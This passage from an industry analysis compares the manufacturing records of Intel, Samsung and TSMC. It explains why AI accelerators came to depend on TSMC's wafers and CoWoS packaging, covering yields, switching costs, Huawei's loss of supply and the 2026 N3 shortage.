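| Snapdragon 855 | December 2018 | TSMC N7 |
| Snapdragon 865 | December 2019 | TSMC N7, improved |
| Snapdragon 888 | December 2020 | Samsung 5nm |
| Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 | November 2021 | Samsung 4nm |
| Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1 | May 2022 | TSMC N4 |
| Snapdragon 8 Gen 2 | November 2022 | TSMC N4 |

The 8+ Gen 1 is about as close as this industry gets to a controlled comparison of two foundries. Qualcomm took a chip already on sale, kept the same processor cores and moved manufacturing from Samsung to TSMC. It claimed clock speeds about 10% higher, or up to 30% less power in the processor and graphics cores. These figures come from the company selling the chip, which may also have fixed other things. But Qualcomm paid to redraw a six-month-old chip for TSMC's design rules, and it probably wouldn't have done that for a small improvement.

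Yields are harder to pin down, because Samsung doesn't publish them. On its April 2022 earnings call, it said that 5nm yields had matured and that 4nm had started slowly but was back on the planned curve. Korean press reports that winter put the yield of the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 at about 35%, against 70% for TSMC's comparable process. For a 1 cm² die, the simple yield formula gives about 1.0 and 0.4 defects per cm². The press figures came from unnamed sources and usually lacked a die size, so they deserve the same suspicion as the 10% once reported for Intel's 18A. But Samsung itself acknowledged the slow start, and Qualcomm's move is consistent with it.

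Samsung then tried to get ahead with a new transistor. On 30 June 2022 it announced production of a 3nm process with nanosheet transistors, six months before TSMC's N3 and more than three years before N2, TSMC's first process to use them. The first known buyers made bitcoin-mining machines, whose chips tolerate defects well because they are small and repeat one simple circuit many times. Samsung described the yields as stable. A year later, a Korean brokerage estimated them at around 60%, and in 2024 press reports on the second version mentioned 20% or less. These figures are hard to reconcile, but Samsung's choice of chips for its own phones offers further evidence. Every Galaxy S25, launched in early 2025, used a Qualcomm chip made by TSMC. Samsung's first 3nm phone processor, the Exynos 2500, appeared that summer, three years after the announcement.

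### Weighing the explanations

The absence of EUV can't by itself explain why Intel's 10nm failed. TSMC's first N7 didn't use EUV either, and it reached volume more than a year before Intel's 10nm at a similar density. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has since made 7nm-class chips on DUV machines because export controls keep it from buying EUV ones. Late adoption of EUV is nonetheless the usual explanation for Intel's decline, and Intel came to share it. In April 2024 Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive, partly blamed the company's factory losses on the earlier decision against EUV.

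Intel's density target was much harder to reach without EUV. A standard EUV machine can just barely print a 36 nm pitch in one exposure, but in 2017 no chipmaker had EUV machines reliable enough for volume production. Intel's realistic choices were therefore to relax the pitch by a few nanometres or to be late.

The density target looks like the better of the two explanations for Intel's 10nm problems, although TSMC claims a larger gain from 16nm to N7, more than three times compared with Intel's 2.7. TSMC started from a less dense process and had an intermediate 10nm node, which it used for a year or so, mainly for Apple. Intel tried to cover a similar distance in one jump, with a new metal and a new kind of contact. Its engineers then had to find faults in several unfamiliar steps at once, which TSMC largely avoided by making the changes more gradually.

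A shortage of outside customers is a more doubtful cause. Intel had very few when it led at 22nm and 14nm, and it sold hundreds of millions of processors a year, so it had enough wafers to learn from. In the 2010s, however, the phone market gave TSMC a large and growing supply of small chips to make on fixed deadlines. Intel tried to sell phone processors but gave up in 2016, and a plan for LG to build a phone chip on Intel's 10nm process came to nothing. Outside customers would probably have helped Intel, if only because the risk of losing them would have put pressure on it to improve.

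Intel lacked a working 10nm process, and more capital spending wouldn't have fixed that quickly. Swan, then finance chief, mentioned on the April 2018 call that Intel had bought 10nm equipment it was not yet using. Critics of Intel's management often point to the money that went to shareholders, and the company did spend $5.8 billion on share buybacks in the first half of 2018 while cutting operating costs as a share of revenue.

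Other decisions seem more damaging. Intel delayed 10nm in 2015 but was still presenting the 2.7x density target in 2017. It had also tied its new processor designs to 10nm, so the designs were delayed too. It did not release Rocket Lake, a desktop chip that adapted a 10nm design to 14nm, until 2021. Meanwhile, 14nm chips were selling very well. Krzanich said that improvements to 14nm gave Intel "breathing room", and Renduchintala acknowledged that 14nm's strength was a factor in the timing of 10nm. A foundry whose customers had N7 as an alternative would have had less time to get its new process working.

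Samsung's case is harder to explain than Intel's, because Samsung adopted EUV first and had the outside customers and phone business that Intel lacked. Its troubles suggest that adopting a technology early helps little, and can even hurt, if the older alternative isn't good enough to keep customers in the meantime. TSMC could sell N7 while it learned EUV on N7+, but Samsung had no DUV 7nm process to sell. That doesn't explain the weak yields at 4nm, which was Samsung's third or fourth process with EUV. Samsung's engineering was apparently worse at getting a process from first production to good yields, but the company has published too little for outsiders to tell why.

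### The rivals in late 2026

Intel has recovered some ground. In *Comments from CEO Lip-Bu Tan and CFO Dave Zinsner* (2026), the prepared remarks for its July earnings call, Intel reported that 18A was in volume production for several PC processors, with output about 25% above target for the quarter. The first 18A server chip had also launched. Intel gave no yield figure, but since the start of the year it had halved the cost of its main version of Panther Lake, the leading 18A laptop chip, and costs rarely fall that fast unless yields are rising.

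Almost all of this work is for Intel itself. Its foundry division had revenue of $5.8 billion in the quarter, of which outside customers paid $293 million, or about 5%. It lost $2.1 billion.

Intel's business making chips for outside customers may be starting to grow. On 18 November 2026, Tan said that Intel had just signed its first outside customer for 18A. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's technology chief later specified 18A-P, an improved version that entered risk production in June. Intel did not name the customer or explain how the deal differs from one in August, when the Japanese chip designer Socionext said it would use 18A-P. Press reports have linked Apple to the process, but neither company has confirmed a deal. *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, notes that without a volume or production date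 it is too early to judge how much revenue the contract will add. The contract is separate from a packaging agreement that Intel announced with Microsoft the same day.

Larger customers may be more interested in 14A, the node after 18A. In 2025 Intel warned that it might abandon 14A if it found no major outside customer. In April 2026 it reported that several unnamed companies were evaluating its design kits, though this commits them to very little (Intel, *1Q2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). During the second quarter it committed to high-volume production in 2028, after risk production of its own chips in the second half of 2027. TSMC's A14 has almost the same schedule. Intel says that 14A has fewer defects than 18A had at the same stage, which is encouraging.

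Samsung has moved to 2nm. In December 2025 it announced the Exynos 2600, its first phone processor on that process, and it has a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla in Texas. These two projects will test whether its second generation of nanosheet products can reach good yields sooner than the first did.

The research firm TrendForce estimated that TSMC had 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, with Samsung at 5.9% and SMIC at 5.4%. In early 2021 TSMC had about 55% and Samsung 17%. The figures cover all nodes, including old ones used for power chips and display drivers, so they don't measure the leading edge directly. TSMC's share there is probably higher, since SMIC has no EUV machines and Intel's factories make chips almost entirely for Intel.

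## Why AI accelerators came to depend on TSMC

TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced chip manufacturing, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. TSMC's share of AI accelerators, the chips built mainly to train or run AI models, is probably higher. It makes the main dies of every accelerator in the table below. An asterisk marks a process that the chip's designer has not published. Most of these entries come from Epoch AI or *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The entry for Maia 300 comes from *Microsoft Maia 300 leads 2nm race, TSMC's US strategy shifts* (Chang, 2026).

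| Accelerator | Year | Process of the main dies |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | N7 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 4N (N5 family) |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2024 | 4NP (N5 family) |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | N3P* |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 5nm, on 6nm base dies |
| AMD MI350 series | 2025 | 3nm, on 6nm base dies |
| AMD MI400 series, including MI450 | 2026 | 2nm, with 3nm supporting dies |
| Google TPU v6 | 2024 | 5nm* |
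| Google TPU v7 | 2025 | N3E* |
| Google TPU v8 | 2026 | N3 family* |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2024 | 5nm* |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2025 | 3nm |
| Microsoft Maia 100 | 2023 | N5 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 2026 | 3nm |
| Microsoft Maia 300 | 2026 | 2nm* |

### Large dies and limited power

Nvidia's A100 die measures 826 mm² and its H100 die 814 mm², both close to the largest that a standard lithography machine can print. At this size, if defects rose from 0.1 to 0.2 per cm², Nvidia would lose more than half of its defect-free dies, according to the simple yield formula. It can still sell many H100s with defects because it enables at most 132 of the chip's 144 processing blocks.

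AMD's choice of TSMC for the MI300X suggests that low defect rates only partly explain why AI accelerators came to depend on the company. The MI300X spreads its computing over eight dies of little more than 1 cm² each, and dies that small would have tolerated a process with more defects.

Electricity is another reason. A data centre can draw only so much power from the grid, so chips that do the same work with less power let the owner install more of them. N2's stated power saving over N3E would allow 33–43% more computing for the same electricity. The real gain is smaller, because memory, networking and cooling also draw power, and a better logic process does little to reduce that.

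For years, accelerator designers did not use TSMC's newest node. Nvidia launched Blackwell on the N5 family in 2024, a year after Apple had put N3 in the iPhone. Very large dies had to wait until phone chips had brought the defect rate down. The gap has since narrowed, with AMD and reportedly Microsoft using 2nm within about a year of N2's first volume production. AMD splits its processors into several dies, and *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Microsoft does too. Splitting a processor this way makes the higher defect rate of a new process easier to tolerate.

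### Joining the processor to its memory

An accelerator spends much of its time fetching data, so it needs fast memory close to the processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips, and each stack in an H100 has 1,024 data lines. With five stacks, the processor needs more than 5,000 lines to memory alone, far more than an ordinary package can fit.

TSMC connects processors to HBM with a packaging method called CoWoS. TSMC places the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring that links them with short, dense connections. It then mounts the assembly on a conventional base.

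SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM, not TSMC, and a shortage of it would delay an accelerator from any foundry. Designers depended on TSMC to attach the memory, because it was the only company doing this at very large scale when demand rose sharply. TSMC is now also moving into the memory stack, and it lists HBM base dies among the products that use N3.

Packaging capacity was small at first. Epoch AI's *Methodology* collects analysts' estimates of 13,000–16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 two years later. TSMC already produces packages of about 43 cm², five times the area of the largest single exposure, and at most sixteen of these fit on a 300 mm wafer. It is also developing packages nine and fourteen times the area of that exposure, as 张 reports from the October call.

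AI accelerators still depend less on TSMC for CoWoS packaging than for wafers. No subcontractor makes N3 wafers, but according to Chiam and colleagues, specialist packaging companies have done some of the CoWoS work before, and Nvidia used one of them, Amkor, for H200 chips meant for China.

### The cost of changing foundry

Software can regenerate much of a chip's logic for another foundry's rules. The circuits that connect to HBM and other chips are harder to move, because they depend on the exact electrical behaviour of the transistors. Engineers have to redesign them, make test chips and measure the results. The designer then pays for a new set of masks and waits months for the first wafers, and a serious mistake means repeating part of this process.

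On TSMC's July 2026 earnings call, Wei said the whole process takes about five years. That figure includes the time needed to prepare factory capacity, and Wei has an interest in making it sound hard to leave TSMC. Qualcomm began selling the TSMC version of its Samsung-made phone chip only about six months after the original, but it had long experience with both foundries and must have started the work well before the launch. Two or three years seems a fairer guess for a company that is new to a foundry with spare capacity, which is still longer than the gap between most accelerator generations.

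A chip designer can use two foundries at once, as Nvidia did in 2020. TSMC made the A100 on N7, while Samsung made the GeForce RTX 30 gaming chips on an 8nm process without EUV. The two products shared an architecture but had separate layouts. The A100 has about 66 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 45 million for the largest gaming chip.

Samsung's 8nm was an improved 10nm process, and Nvidia probably chose it for price and availability, so the comparison is not a clean test of the two companies. It does show that Nvidia was willing to compromise on its gaming chips. Gamers could accept a less efficient chip if it was cheap enough, and gaming cards didn't need CoWoS because they use ordinary graphics memory. Nvidia kept its most expensive product, which had the biggest die, at TSMC, and in 2022 it moved the gaming chips there too.

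### No ready alternative in 2023

Demand for accelerators jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Intel was not yet selling any product made with EUV, and Samsung was still recovering from its poor start at 4nm. Even Intel used TSMC's 5nm process for its own accelerator, Gaudi 3.

TSMC, by contrast, had been making N5 chips in volume for more than two years. Apple's move to N3 in 2023 probably helped too, by freeing some N5 capacity just as Nvidia wanted more. A rival could not have caught up quickly by spending money. Wei said in April 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. A factory begun in 2023 would therefore have reached full output between 2026 and 2028.

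This timing seems to matter more than any of the technical reasons. Designers might have accepted slightly worse transistors, as Nvidia's gaming division did, but no other supplier had enough working capacity.

### Huawei without TSMC

Huawei is the only large accelerator designer that had to leave TSMC. TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910, launched in 2019, on its N7+ process. After losing TSMC's supply in September 2020, Huawei moved the design to SMIC's 7nm-class process and sold the result as the Ascend 910B.

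In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. The die had apparently reached Huawei through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered it from TSMC. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. US officials later told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. TechInsights also found TSMC dies in the newer Ascend 910C, which joins two of them in one package.

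Huawei was therefore still selling accelerators with TSMC silicon years after the cut-off, which suggests that SMIC could not make enough good dies. Memory was a separate problem. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new US controls restricted the trade.

Losing TSMC would probably hurt an American chip designer less than it hurt Huawei, because the American company could go to Samsung or Intel and use EUV. But Huawei had one of the strongest design teams in the industry and a government eager to help, and it still struggled to replace TSMC's supply.

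### How much capacity AI uses

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers (3nm to 5nm), which are also used to make phone and PC chips.

Neither TSMC nor its customers publish wafer counts, so Epoch infers both halves of the fraction:

- **Supply:** Epoch divides TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated price per wafer, about $20,000 for 3nm, and scales the result up to allow for other manufacturers.
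- **Demand:** It estimates how many accelerators each company sold, adds Nvidia's and AMD's inventories, and converts the chips into wafers using die sizes and yields.

Epoch also shifts the period, because a factory finishes a die weeks before the accelerator ships. The four companies used roughly 400,000 of the 3.2–3.5 million wafers supplied. For HBM, Epoch compares dollar values instead of units.

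The CoWoS figure is less certain, because TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity and Epoch interpolates between analysts' year-end estimates. In its May 2026 update, Epoch estimated that the four companies accounted for nearly all CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025, and 80–85% after TSMC expanded capacity. It estimated their share of logic at about 11% across 2024 and 2025.

Chiam and colleagues give much higher figures for logic. In March 2026, they expected AI to take just under 60% of N3 output that year and 86% in 2027. The two estimates are compatible because they measure different things.

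| | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2025 | 2026 and 2027, forecast |
| Share of what | All 3nm to 5nm wafers | N3 wafers only |
| What counts as AI | Accelerators from four designers | All AI accelerators, their host processors and networking chips |
| Result | About 12% | Just under 60%, then 86% |

The choice of wafers explains much of the gap. Most 2025 accelerators used the N5 family, but in 2026 nearly all the main designers moved to N3 at once. Epoch's quarterly figures put global 3nm output at about 1.4 million wafers in 2025, so the four companies' 400,000 wafers would have been about 28% of it if they had all been 3nm. Growing demand and the wider definition account for the rest of the gap. The two groups hardly disagree about supply, since Epoch's counts of TSMC's 3nm wafers for 2025 are only 4–13% above SemiAnalysis's.

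### The N3 shortage

When AI chips used only a small share of advanced logic capacity, their designers could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers. This gets harder as AI becomes the main customer. Chiam and colleagues calculate that diverting a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 would yield about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, if enough memory and packaging were available. Each wafer would yield only six or seven GPUs, because each GPU needs two very large dies.

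TSMC does not normally add capacity to a node that has reached its planned size. It made an exception for N3, as Wei explained in April in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). By October the plan included four factories:

| N3 factory | Volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 |
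| Tainan, a further factory | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

None of these will help in 2026. In the meantime, TSMC is converting N5 equipment to N3 and using spare capacity at N7 and N5 factories for some of the work. It has also raised its 2026 investment budget to $60–64 billion, compared with $101 billion for the previous three years combined.

Chiam and colleagues think TSMC was "caught flat-footed", noting that its investment did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began. TSMC had some reason for caution, because customers competing for scarce chips tend to overstate what they need, and an unused factory is very expensive. Wei said in July that he believed each customer's forecast but not the sum of them, and that TSMC was checking the progress of data centres itself. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that in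 October Wei could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow.

It is also unclear whether wafers are the only bottleneck. SemiAnalysis described CoWoS packaging as "tight but easing" in March, but in July Wei said packaging was in such short supply that it was limiting his customers' growth.

### Who is using something else

Samsung's processes can replace TSMC's, but few AI chips have used them so far. Samsung made Baidu's first Kunlun accelerator on 14nm in 2020 and packaged it with HBM. More recently it won orders for Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, but Chiam and colleagues report that Tesla is developing both at TSMC as well. They also say that Samsung has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. Developing a chip for both manufacturers takes extra design work, which makes sense mainly for a company that doubts either one can supply enough.

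Intel's recent successes with AI chip designers are mostly in packaging. Its EMIB method embeds small silicon bridges in the package where two dies meet, instead of laying a large interposer under all the dies. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges. In November 2026 Microsoft announced that it would use EMIB-T for its custom data-centre chips, according to TechPowerUp's *Microsoft to Use Intel's EMIB Advanced Packaging Technology*. Google has reportedly chosen it for a coming TPU (Shilov, 2026, *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*). The technology has yet to be proven in high-volume production, and Chang reported yield problems in October.

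Intel's EMIB packaging can replace TSMC's CoWoS, but it doesn't replace TSMC's wafers. Microsoft reportedly relies on TSMC's 2nm process for its Maia 300 chip, and a different package would not change that. TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, welcomed EMIB-T, a version of EMIB, in July because more packaging capacity elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers.

Terafab, a chip factory project in Texas started by Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX, could end up relying on either Intel or TSMC. The planned process was Intel's 14A, but in early October 2026 Musk confirmed that he was also talking to TSMC. Days later he rejected rumours that TSMC would take over the project, and Intel reaffirmed its 14A deal (Shilov, 2026, *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab*). On 15 October TSMC's Wei said that several forms of cooperation were possible but that TSMC would have to run the factory. By November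 Musk was reportedly willing to accept this, but *Musk könnte TSMC laut Digitimes doch die Terafab betreiben lassen* (Seyfferth, 2026) bases that on a single report in the Taiwanese trade press.

Terafab would give Musk's companies a source of advanced chips independent of TSMC if it uses Intel's process. If TSMC runs it, the companies would get more capacity in Texas but would still depend on TSMC.
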